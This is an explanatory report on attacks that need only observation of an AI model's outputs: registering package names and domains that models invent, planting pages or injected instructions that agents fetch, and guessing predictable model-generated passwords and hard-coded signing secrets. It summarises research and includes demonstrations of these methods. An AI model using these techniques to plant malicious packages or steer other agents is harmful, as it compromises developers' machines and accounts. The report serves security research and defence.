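# Attacks on AI systems that need only observation of their outputs

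## What these attacks are and what they require

In some attacks on AI systems, the attacker asks a deployed model ordinary questions, notes what it tends to answer, and prepares something that fits those answers: a software package, a web domain, a page that an AI search tool will read, or a list of likely passwords. The harm comes later, when someone else gets a similar answer and acts on it. The attacker needs no access to the model's training data, its parameters or anyone else's conversations with it.

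Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, demonstrated a complete attack in *Can you trust ChatGPT’s package recommendations?* (2023). Playing the attacker, he asked ChatGPT how to connect a program to a database, and ChatGPT recommended installing a package that did not exist. Lanyado published one under that name. In a second conversation, playing an ordinary programmer, he asked a similar question and got the same recommendation. He copied the install command correctly, and the package's code ran on the programmer's machine. In this demonstration, the code only sent the machine's name and a file location back to a server, but a real attacker could have included any code.

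### How a model comes to name something that does not exist

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that at a low temperature the model almost always picks the most likely token, so it gives much the same answer each time. At a high temperature, less likely tokens come up more often.

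The model generates a package name as it does any other word, from patterns in its training data, without looking anything up. The result is often a real name, because real names are common in that data, but sometimes it is a plausible name that nobody has ever used. Researchers call fluent, confident output that is false a hallucination, a term that also covers made-up research papers and historical events. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) regard hallucination as a by-product of generating text by probability, and doubt that anyone can remove it entirely without changing the basic design of these models. The narrower case that matters here is the hallucinated identifier, which is a package name, code repository, web address or similar reference that a model produces for something that does not exist.

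Invented package names can derive from real ones. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, claimed one such name in January 2026 before anyone else could. Aikido explains it as a fusion of two real packages with similar names. Lanyado instead suspected stale training data, which could lead ChatGPT to recommend a package that no longer exists.

These attacks are more dangerous when the target is an agent, a language model connected to tools that let it fetch pages, install software or run commands. A chatbot's user has to install what it recommends and may notice something odd first, but an agent can install it without anyone checking. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in coding assistants. The user asks for a project by its short name, the model plans the steps and supplies the full address, and the agent fetches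 whatever is at that address. The fetched text then becomes part of the input the model uses to choose its next action. If the address is wrong, a stranger's instructions can end up running on the user's computer.

Retrieval means looking up outside documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to use in its answer. It helps with invented names, since the model can copy a reference from a page instead of generating one. Spracklen and colleagues judge that retrieval and agent designs have made hallucinations rarer and less severe but have not eliminated them. Retrieval also gives outsiders a new way to influence the model's answers, because anyone can write a page that it might retrieve.

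A package registry is a public catalogue from which programmers install software by name. The two largest are npm, for the language JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Each hosts a huge number of free components, and a one-line command fetches any of them. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). Names mostly go to whoever takes them first, though npm lets an organisation own a prefix under which no outsider can publish, and PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names.

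### The shared pattern

MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes the pattern in two entries in ATLAS, its catalogue for AI systems. *Discover LLM Hallucinations* covers observation, in which the attacker prompts a model and identifies references to things that don't exist. *Publish Hallucinated Entities* covers preparation, in which the attacker creates the missing package, website or email address. The victim, a person or an agent, must then receive the reference and use it.

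The model's mistake becomes an attack when someone registers the package name it made up. While the name is unregistered, a programmer who follows the model's advice gets an error message and loses a minute. Once an attacker registers the name, the same command succeeds. Spracklen and colleagues point out that this defeats the most obvious safeguard, checking a suggested name against the registry's own list, because the name is now on the list.

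Spira and colleagues contrast this kind of attack with those that send material to a chosen victim, such as an email or calendar invitation containing instructions for the victim's AI assistant. Here the attacker waits for a victim's own request to pull the material in, without knowing in advance whose request it will be. The method is therefore poorly suited to reaching one particular person, though it may work very well for reaching many people. Attackers who simply publish something harmful usually face a trade-off. They can easily post it on an obscure site, where few assistants will ever find it, but getting it onto a popular site tends to require breaking in. An invented name can avoid this trade-off when it comes up in answer to a common request, because many people already make that request and the model misdirects some of them.

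### What the attacker needs

Churilov describes the minimum these attacks require, using a threat model from earlier work by Spracklen's team. The attacker is an outsider who can register packages but does not break into the company that supplies the model, train the model further, or have privileged access to users' machines. The only expense is the fee for querying the models, which Churilov puts at about $1,160 for a survey the size of the study's own, which collected nearly 200,000 answers from five models. Registering web domains, unlike packages, costs money, though Unit 42 describes the barrier as negligible for the common endings.

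The attacker does not need to query the model the victim uses. MITRE notes that different models produce the same hallucinations, and Churilov counted 104 package names that all five tested models invented.

Other conditions are outside the attacker's control. The model has to give other people the same answer, and it often does. In tests by Spracklen and colleagues, about 45% of the invented package names came back every time the team repeated the prompt. The name also has to be available, the registry has to allow it, and somebody has to act on the answer without checking who is behind the name. So an attack that is easy to attempt won't necessarily succeed often, though discussions of the subject can easily confuse ease with success.

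"Only observation" describes only the attacker's access to the AI system, and even there it is slightly loose, because the attacker asks the system questions, as any customer may, rather than eavesdropping on other users. Outside the system, the attacker has to do things such as open an account, upload code, buy a domain, write pages, or try a password on somebody's login. Many of these acts leave records with platform operators, which run package registries, code hosts, add-on marketplaces and domain registries and can undo some of the acts. For example, when npm takes down a malicious package, it can put its own placeholder under the name.

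Defenders can make the same observations as attackers. Unit 42 collected domains that models invent for well-known brands, then watched for anyone registering one. But a registration alone proves little. Churilov found one invented package name that somebody had registered with malware after the study's test runs, and another that held an empty package whose publisher described it as a name reservation. Churilov does not infer intent from registrations, because researchers and defenders reserve names too.

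### From typosquatting to slopsquatting

The practice of registering a name in the hope that others will reach it by mistake predates language models. In typosquatting, the mistake is a typing error. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat* describes fraudsters registering slightly misspelled copies of legitimate domains for use in phishing. Typosquatting also affects package registries, and *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) cites Nikolai Tschacher's 2016 University of Hamburg master's thesis on that problem. Churilov describes the typical false name as one or two characters away from a real one.

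Dependency confusion removed the need for someone to make a mistake. Many companies keep private packages for internal use. In February 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed that an outsider could publish a package with the same name on a public registry, and some installation tools would fetch it instead, for instance because it had a higher version number. Birsan got code running inside more than 35 companies this way, including Apple and Microsoft, and earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw. But he first had to find the internal names in leaked files and error messages, which was slow manual work.

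In June 2023, Lanyado warned of another source of names, the model itself. He called the technique "AI package hallucination" and argued that it let attackers avoid familiar methods such as typosquatting, which already looked suspicious and which defenders could already detect. The difference from typosquatting now looks smaller than he suggested. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 differ from a registered package's name by a single character, so a tool that looks for near-misses could flag about half of them.

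"Slopsquatting" means registering a package name that language models tend to invent. The word combines "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting", and dates from April 2025. Seth Larson, a developer in residence at the Python Software Foundation, suggested it in a conversation with Andrew Nesbitt, the creator of the software-tracking project Ecosyste.ms, and Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket on 8 April, credited Larson with coining the word and Nesbitt with popularizing it. Other researchers have since applied the idea to more than packages. Unit 42 uses "phantom squatting" for web domains, and Spira and colleagues use "adversarial hallusquatting" for code repositories and for skills, which are add-ons of instructions and code that an agent can install from a marketplace.

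### Three families

That history is all about names, but an attacker who watches a model's outputs can prepare other things as well.

The simplest attacks predict an output and require only a list of likely ones. Suppose many people ask a chatbot for a strong password. If some strings come up far more often than they would by chance, an attacker can collect them by asking the same question many times, then try them first when guessing passwords. The attacker doesn't need to register or publish anything. The attack works because a password is useful only if other people can't predict it.

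In a second family of attacks, the attacker claims a name that a model suggests and controls what that name points to. Lanyado's demonstration is one example. The name can also be that of a repository, a skill or a phantom domain, which is a web domain that a model invents for a real organisation and that an outsider could register. MITRE also includes email addresses and company names.

In the third family, the attacker publishes content that a model will retrieve. The model does not need to invent anything, because the AI search tool finds a real page and builds its answer from it. Attackers have the most opportunity in a data void, a question with so little reliable material online that a few pages can determine what a search returns. This family fits the description "only observation" least well, because the attacker's own text becomes part of the material the model uses to answer. However,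 the attacker has no more access to the AI system than anyone else with a website.

Some actual cases fit more than one of these categories. Spira and colleagues tested repositories and skills with names that models had invented. These also contained text meant to steer any agent that fetched them. This is indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in outside content so that a model reading it follows them.

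An invented name can also persist beyond the answer in which it first appeared. The name Eriksen registered first appeared in a single batch of 47 AI-written skills, and according to Aikido, real agents were trying to run it, although nobody had planted it. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, from August 2026, describes a related problem in which researchers found references to unclaimed names in documentation for AI systems on 120 web domains. An attacker could learn those names from the documentation without querying a model, so such cases fall just outside the pattern, though an agent that trusts the reference runs the same risk.

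## Predictable passwords and why models repeat themselves

Language models often repeat an answer even when asked for something random, such as a password. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

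### Why a random request gets a predictable answer

Some of this comes from the training text. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the frequency of 42 to how often the number appears there. But most of the effect seems to arise later, during instruction tuning, when developers take a base model, which has been trained on a huge body of text, and train it further to answer requests as an assistant.

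*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Ansari calculated the probability that each model gave to every number in a range, rather than collecting answers and counting them. He then measured how uneven the probabilities were by the share that would have to move to other numbers to make them equal. For numbers from 1 to 30, all 15 models became less even after tuning. One small Google model went from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum possible, and gave practically all its probability to 17.

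Jang and colleagues found the same thing with a different method. In a model family whose developers released every training stage, the error grew at each stage after the base model. In another family, a version with extensive extra training on ordinary text and code did no worse than the base model, while the instruction-tuned version did far worse. Instruction tuning, rather than extra training in general, therefore appears to cause the increase.

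Raising the temperature helps less than one might expect. The model gives each token a score and divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens' scores differ by g, the odds between them are e^(g/T) to 1. Jang and colleagues measured differences above 14 on some tasks. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to 1. At 2, the highest setting OpenAI allowed, the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17. High temperatures also tend to make the text incoherent.

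Other decoding settings don't cause the concentration either. Many products discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, but Ansari found that a common form of this changed the distribution only slightly. The concentration is already in the model's own probabilities, and it can also make a model repeat an invented package name or web address.

It is less clear how far different models share these habits. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives reasons to expect that they do: developers draw on overlapping collections of web text, use similar designs and tune their models in similar ways. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, both from one model and across models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that much of the measured similarity arises because any two answers to the same prompt will look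 somewhat alike.

Models seem to share habits more than exact answers, which matters because a password has to match exactly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scores models on a scale where a value near 1 means that two models' answers are about as alike as two answers from one model. Similarity of meaning scored 0.905, but one measure of shared wording, which is more relevant to passwords, scored only 0.341. Ansari's results fit the same pattern. The tuned models nearly all avoided round numbers and the two ends of the range, but the numbers they chose most often differed.

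### Two ways to measure unpredictability

Security researchers measure unpredictability in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities, so 20 bits corresponds to about a million. Suppose a process produces each output x with probability p(x). Its Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. This is an average of how surprising the outputs are. Min-entropy depends only on the likeliest output:

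H∞ = −log₂ (max p(x))

When all outputs are equally likely, the two measures are equal. A random string of 16 characters from a set of 70 has about 98 bits (16 × 6.13) by either measure.

Shannon entropy and min-entropy can differ greatly when outputs are not equally likely. For example, a generator that gives the same password half the time and a perfectly random 100-bit string the other half has a Shannon entropy of 51 bits but a min-entropy of 1 bit. An attacker who tries the common password first succeeds half the time. Because attackers guess the most likely passwords first, Shannon entropy can overstate a generator's security.

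### Irregular's study

The AI security company Irregular published the main measurement for passwords, *Vibe Password Generation*, in February 2026. Its researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to generate a password 50 times each, using a one-line prompt and a temperature of 0.7. Each run was a separate conversation, so no model could see its earlier answers.

Claude produced only 30 different passwords in 50 runs, and one of them came up 18 times. A handful of characters appeared in every password, while most letters of the alphabet never appeared. No password used the same character twice, which would be very unlikely across 50 random strings. Irregular suggests this may be because repeated characters look less random.

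GPT-5.2 usually offered several passwords at once, giving 135 in 50 runs. Irregular looked at the first password from each run and found that nearly all began with the same letter. Almost half of Gemini's passwords began with a single letter, in upper or lower case.

Irregular also varied Claude's temperature, with ten runs at each setting. At 0, Claude produced its most common password all ten times. At 1.0, the highest setting available, it produced that password twice. Ten runs are too few to show how much the higher temperature helped, but any repeat in so few runs is a failure.

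The researchers then estimated Shannon entropy in two ways. For Claude, they counted which characters appeared at each position and added up the entropy of each position. The total was about 27 bits, against about 98 for a random string of that length. This method ignores links between characters, which pushes the estimate up because the first few characters of these passwords often determine the rest. The small sample pushes it down.

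For GPT-5.2, they used a feature that returns the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. They estimated that one 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy, compared with just over 120 for a random one. Most characters contributed less than one bit, so each was easier to guess than a coin flip. One character had a probability of 99.7%. This estimate is based on a single response, and other responses could have higher or lower entropy.

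A 20-bit password takes about a million guesses to crack. Irregular says this takes seconds, which assumes that the attacker has stolen a website's file of hashed (scrambled) passwords and that the hashes are fast to compute. A login page that blocks an account after a few wrong attempts would normally prevent an attacker from making that many guesses.

That protection does much less against Claude's favourite password. Irregular saw it 18 times in 50 runs, so its estimated probability is 18/50, or 0.36. The estimated min-entropy is therefore

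H∞ ≈ −log₂ 0.36 ≈ 1.5 bits

An attacker who knew that someone had obtained a password from this model in this way would guess it on the first try about one time in three, and limits on login attempts can't prevent that.

### What 50 runs can and cannot settle

Fifty runs are enough to show that a password that appears in 36% of them is common. The usual 95% confidence interval for that frequency runs from about 24% to 50%, which puts the min-entropy between about 1.0 and 2.1 bits. Any value in that range is too low for a password. The result depends on the set-up, though. Irregular used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own apps, and notes that those apps may behave somewhat differently.

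The sample is much less useful for models that don't visibly repeat themselves. If all 50 passwords had been different, each would have an estimated probability of 1/50, and the formula would give 5.6 bits, as it would for a perfect generator. Fifty runs are too few to distinguish a password that comes up once in a thousand requests from one that will never come up again. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), which tests random numbers rather than passwords, uses 1,000 answers per setting and criticizes an earlier study for relying on 100.

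Common password strength meters don't detect this problem. Irregular tested one of Claude's passwords on several of them. Some, including the password manager KeePass, estimated its entropy at around 100 bits, and zxcvbn estimated that cracking it would take centuries. These meters check a single string for its length, its mix of characters, and any dictionary words or familiar formats. But entropy is a property of the process that produced the string, and a meter can't detect that a chatbot has given the same string to thousands of other people unless someone adds such strings to its list.

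### Retests and an earlier test

GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked passwords and keys, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. It collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models from 11 providers. Claude Opus 4.6 was again the worst, with only 35% of its passwords unique. For the open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, between 50% and 60% were unique. Every password from the GPT-5 family was unique.

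A check for duplicate passwords alone would pass the GPT-5 models, but they still reused fragments. One six-character fragment appeared in 6% of GPT-5.2's passwords, billions of times the rate expected by chance. A Llama model put one fragment in 96% of its passwords. Models from four providers shared another fragment, which is the best evidence that models from different companies have password habits in common.

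In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 "random" 16-character strings from each of six models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.20. They tested whether all 95 printable characters came up equally often, and all six models failed. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the characters, though Gemini used 94. The test covers only single characters, so it can't give the odds of guessing a whole string. Separately, Guo and colleagues saw another model, Qwen3.5-27B, repeatedly begin strings with the same few characters.

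Some evidence suggests that not every model fails at every random task. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers chose almost evenly when asked for a random four-digit PIN, although several collapsed on coin flips and small ranges of numbers. The language of the request also mattered. Kimi-K2.5 chose fairly evenly between −10 and 10 in English but collapsed completely in Chinese. A score for overall evenness does not measure min-entropy, so one PIN could still be too common.

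Almost a year before Irregular, the security company Kaspersky had estimated how easily AI-generated passwords could be cracked. Alexey Antonov, who leads its data science team, generated 1,000 passwords with models including ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek, and assessed them with a machine-learning tool (Kaspersky, 2025). The tool rated 88% of DeepSeek's passwords and 87% of Llama's as too weak, against 33% of ChatGPT's. Between 26% and 32% of each model's passwords lacked a digit or a special character, and according to SecurityBrief UK, DeepSeek and Llama sometimes produced thinly disguised dictionary words.

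Kaspersky's percentages can't be compared with Irregular's bits. Antonov's tool tested passwords one at a time, so it could pass a strong-looking password that the model gives to everybody. ChatGPT's lower failure rate may partly reflect this, since almost all of its passwords shared several of the same characters. Kaspersky also sells a password manager, which it recommends at the end of its announcement, though using a password manager is sound advice.

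### Passwords that end up in software

A programmer who asks a coding agent to set up a database may never notice that the agent chose a password. Irregular found such passwords in configuration files that agents had written. It also found OpenAI's browsing agent making up a password while registering an account on a website.

GitGuardian tried to measure how common model-generated passwords are. It built simple statistical profiles of which characters tend to follow which in each model's passwords, and compared them with 34 million passwords it had seen on the code-hosting site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. About 28,000 matched, or roughly one in 1,200. A match does not confirm that a model generated the password. Of about 8,700 code changes containing a password attributed to an Anthropic model, only 41 named Claude as co-author, although that label is optional. GitGuardian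 concluded that the problem is not widespread. But its sample covers only passwords exposed on GitHub, which were already compromised. Predictability adds the most risk to passwords that nobody has leaked, which are harder to count.

Generated applications also contain secrets other than user passwords, and models can repeat these more crudely. For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the web security company Invicti had a range of models write 20,656 complete applications, varying the themes, programming tools and temperature. The same secret appeared in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. Several models used it, though each model also had its own set of secrets that it used often.

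The danger depends on what the secret protects. Many web applications log people in by issuing a token that states who they are, which the server signs with a secret string. Anyone who can guess the string can sign a token that identifies them as an administrator. Invicti's researcher did this to one of the generated applications. Invicti attributes the predictable secrets to models copying examples from the code they were trained on. Copying a secret is a different failure from generating one that isn't random enough, but an attacker can guess the secret in both cases.

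Smaller tests found the same weakness. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) compared applications generated with and without an explicit list of security requirements. Without the list, hard-coded secrets led to two critical flaws that let an outsider forge a login. Both flaws were absent or reduced in the matching versions generated with the list. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports a test in which three coding agents each built a game, and all three left in a fallback signing secret. None of these tests shows how many such applications are running on the public internet with the secret unchanged.

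### Calling a secure generator instead

A model doesn't need to make up the password itself. Operating systems come with a cryptographically secure random generator, a program designed so that all outputs are equally likely and earlier ones don't help anyone predict the next. A coding agent can call it with a single command. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) pointed out that language models used to be bad at arithmetic too, and thought predictable passwords looked just as fixable.

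*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports that capable models with tools can produce random numbers reasonably well. But a model that writes its own code to do this may fix the seed, as programmers commonly do. The seed is the starting value of an ordinary random number generator, and fixing it gives the same "random" result on every run. A secure generator avoids this by taking its starting value from the operating system.

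Better prompting is a poor substitute for a secure random generator. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking a model for one random choice per call, including step-by-step reasoning and telling it about its bias. All eight failed, even though the same model could describe the correct distribution almost perfectly when asked. Guo and colleagues got much more even results by having a model write two strings and compare them character by character, but they designed that method for statistical sampling. An agent with access to a secure generator has no reason to use it for a password.

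In Irregular's tests, coding agents did not always call a secure generator when they needed a password. Anthropic's Claude Code typically wrote the password itself when running Opus 4.5 and typically called a secure generator when running Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.6, however, changing "generate" to "suggest" in the request made it write the password itself again. Google's Gemini-CLI responded to that change in the same way. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, used a secure generator only some of the time. With some agents, a request for a "secure" database server often led to a properly random password, while a plainer request could lead to one that the model had made up.

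Users can't reasonably be expected to know that one word makes this difference, so Irregular wants AI companies to train models to use secure generation without being asked. It also recommends that software teams include this requirement in their agents' standing instructions, but rely mainly on technical controls that block or replace passwords the model has written. Gizmodo asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the findings but had received no response by publication. The newest models in these password tests date from the first half of 2026, so later products may do better.

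Even a random password has a weakness if it appears in a chat. Irregular's researchers got a password from Gemini 3 Pro with a warning not to use it because it had passed through servers. Irregular objected that the warning misrepresented the risk, since the password was also weak. But GitGuardian treats the exposure as a real leak, because the provider receives the password and the agent may save it in a log. People can avoid both problems by using a password manager. An agent can avoid them by sending a password generator's output straight to the software's secret storage, so that the password never enters the conversation. Irregular advises security teams to look for predictable passwords that agents have already written into software and replace them.

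## Invented software package names

The one-line command that installs a suggested package downloads it and any other packages it depends on, then puts the files where the programmer's code can load them. The command doesn't check whether this is the package the programmer intended, or whether the name came from a manual or a model.

The new code can run almost at once because a package can include a script that starts during installation. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, a guide published by Aikido, Durnas describes malicious scripts that collect access keys from the machine and send them to the attacker. Some attackers leave the harmful code out of the package and have the installer fetch it from another server, so a simple scan of the package finds nothing.

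Code can also run later, when a program first loads the package. In August 2026, attackers published hundreds of npm packages that had no installation script, so blocking such scripts would not have stopped the attack. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, the infection started when programmers loaded a package in the ordinary way, following its instructions.

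### Why typo protection misses many invented names

npm refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones, which makes typosquatting harder. But as Durnas points out, this rule can't catch an invented name that resembles no real package.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured the edit distance between each of 76,489 invented Python package names and the nearest real one. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. Only 13.4% of the invented names were within two edits of a real package, while 37.9% were three to five edits away and 48.6% were six or more.

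Durnas presents roughly the same split as 13% typos, 38% fusions of two real names and 51% pure fabrications. Edit distance can't show how a name arose, though, because a fusion of two long names can be many edits away from both. Of the invented names, 8.7% were real names in the wrong place, since they belonged to JavaScript packages.

Invented names that several models share are closer to real ones. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 are one edit from a registered package name, and those 54 account for 58% of the mentions. Two edits would be too loose a test because the registries are so large (npm now has about 4.2 million names and PyPI 857,000) that 81 of the 104 are within two edits of a registered name.

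### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, but the 16 models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. Three were from OpenAI and 13 were open models that anyone can download, so the "commercial" average in their results covers only OpenAI's models.

Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. A Llama 2 model wrote the other half, which were programming tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages. Fourteen models answered in both Python and JavaScript, and two answered only in Python, producing 576,000 code samples in total.

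Import statements don't reliably show which packages a piece of code needs. They name modules, the units that a program loads, and a module's name can differ from its package's. Programmers install a package called Pillow, for example, but import it as PIL. The team therefore took names from install commands instead, which appeared in about 7% of the output, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a list of registered packages dated 10 January 2024.

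The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct invented names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the OpenAI models and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and the lowest rate among the open models was 13.63%, from a small DeepSeek model. The true rates could be higher, because an invented name that somebody had already registered would have counted as real.

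To test whether the invented names were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts (about 45% in the team's later article) and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore rerun a prompt a few times to tell whether its invented name tends to recur.

This test covered four models and only Python, and it repeated each prompt word for word. Real users word their requests differently, and the test didn't measure how often a reworded request would produce the same name.

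Changing the sampling settings did not eliminate invented package names. Higher temperatures produced more of them, and at the highest temperatures the open models named more invented packages than real ones. Discarding unlikely tokens also raised the rate slightly. Many of these names are apparently the model's most likely answer, much as 42 is the number GPT-4o gives most often when asked for a random one.

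The team also tested Lanyado's suspicion that stale training data caused the invented names. They found 12,871 packages that were available on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but had since disappeared. Only 133 of these were among the invented names, so deleted packages explain very few of those names.

### Five models in 2026

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models between 22 and 28 April 2026, asking each question once, and collected 199,840 answers. The results below come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026, which replaces all earlier figures.

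| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented package names per mention and the lowest rate per answer. The rate per mention is the chance that a package name given by the model is invented. The rate per answer, which Churilov calls the rate per generation, is the chance that an answer contains at least one invented name. A refusal, which here includes any answer without usable code, names no packages, so it lowers the rate per answer without changing the rate per mention. Excluding refusals raises GPT-5.4-mini's rate per answer from 2.15%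 to about 3.1%, which puts the model in the middle of the group.

The share of answers that contain an invented package name also depends on how many packages each answer names. If every answer named five packages, and each had an independent 5% chance of being invented, about 23% of answers (1 − 0.95⁵) would contain at least one invented name. In Churilov's data, the rate per answer is lower than the rate per package because the models named only about 0.7 packages per answer on average, and many answers named none.

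In March 2024, Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reported that GPT-4 invented package names at a rate of 24.2%, about six times what Spracklen's team found for the same model. Part of the difference may come from the choice of unit, since Lanyado counted answers and Spracklen's team counted mentions. Lanyado also included three more programming languages, two of which, Go and .NET, had many invented names.

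Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the best of 2024, and that the gap between open and closed models has disappeared at this tier. The second conclusion rests on DeepSeek, the only open model of the five. The comparison with 2024 is also weaker because the two studies shared prompts but collected names differently. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements in the answers, whereas the earlier team mostly asked the models to list packages. This difference might partly explain why every 2026 model invented more names in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of 2024. Churilov instead suggests that the cause is Python's less regular naming.

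All five models also invented package names more often on tasks written by Llama 2 (around 5% of mentions) than on Stack Overflow questions (2% to 3%). Neither study sampled programmers' real requests to their assistants, so the rate in everyday use could differ from the rates in both studies. The prompts have been public since January 2025, and if the newer models were trained on them, the measured rates may be too low. Churilov didn't test agents that can look up packages.

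### The names that models share

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. The models Churilov tested shared more names, but still not many. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of names both invented by the number that either invented. The average was 0.22. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, at 0.34, while the two Claude models scored 0.18, lower than most pairs from different companies.

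The 104 names that all five models invented are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Counting only distinct names therefore understates the importance of the overlap. Churilov suggests that the models may share these names because they learned from the same tutorials, which refer to packages loosely, or because they extended the same naming conventions too far. Either would make it hard for one company to fix the problem by adjusting its own model.

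An attacker could not register all 104 names. Four begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation on npm, and PyPI's rules bar some of the others. Churilov no longer gives a figure for how many an outsider could register.

### What the corrections changed

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, 127 shared names and 53 names that an outsider could register, and these figures still circulate. The rates and the number of shared names were too high, mostly because of how Churilov decided which names were invented. Churilov has withdrawn the figure of 53.

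The largest error came from import statements, where the name can differ from the package's name. Code imports the Pillow package as PIL, for example, but the earlier method looked for a package called PIL and so counted a correct import as an invented name. Correcting such errors removed between 144 and 207 mentions per model and 26 of the shared names. The earlier method also checked names against lists from 2025, so it counted some packages as invented although they already existed when the model named them. Other names broke the registries' naming rules, so nobody could have registered them.

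For the fourth version, Churilov checked each name against the live registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as absent only when all four checks agreed. If the package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the date of the model's answer, and still counted the name as invented if it was registered after the answer.

Rates fell by about a fifth for every model, and about a third of the original candidate names dropped out. But the table that matches modules to packages covers only about 1,157 common names, so some correct imports are probably still counted as inventions. The method also overlooks several ways of installing a package, so it misses some inventions.

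A plain count of names not found in the registry can therefore be badly wrong, and in a small study the error can account for most of the result. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), the first version of Raj and Sahu's detector rejected a model's answers to 79% of prompts. After they stopped it from picking up ordinary English words and made it recognize 24 common import names, the figure fell to about 30%.

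### Smaller models on people's own computers

Some programmers run a small open model on their own machine so that their code never leaves it. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this may replace one risk with another, because small models tend to invent more package names than larger ones.

One study tested ten open models and GPT-4o in three languages, repeating each request five times, and measured the share of responses with at least one invented package. In Python, GPT-4o's rate was 3.5%. IBM's Granite 3.0, with 8 billion parameters, reached 46%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion, reached 38%. Rust, a less common language with a smaller registry, had the highest average rate at about 25%.

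A model's size did not reliably predict how often it invented package names. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did so less often overall, but in Python the 8-billion version of Llama 3.1 had a rate of 5.5% and the 70-billion version 26%. Models specialised for programming did worse than general ones, averaging 30% in Python against 15%. These percentages are not directly comparable with Churilov's because they come from older models and different prompts, and because Krishna and colleagues also counted a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended.

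The kind of request can matter more than the model. Raj and Sahu wrote 300 Python prompts and gave Llama 3.1 8B two attempts at each. On routine data-engineering tasks, it never invented a package in both attempts. On prompts designed to elicit invented packages, it did so in 73% of cases. But when ten prompts asked for specific packages that did not exist, the model used the requested name only once, and in six cases it offered only real packages. The average failure rate over all 300 prompts therefore depends mostly on how many of them were designed to elicit invented packages.

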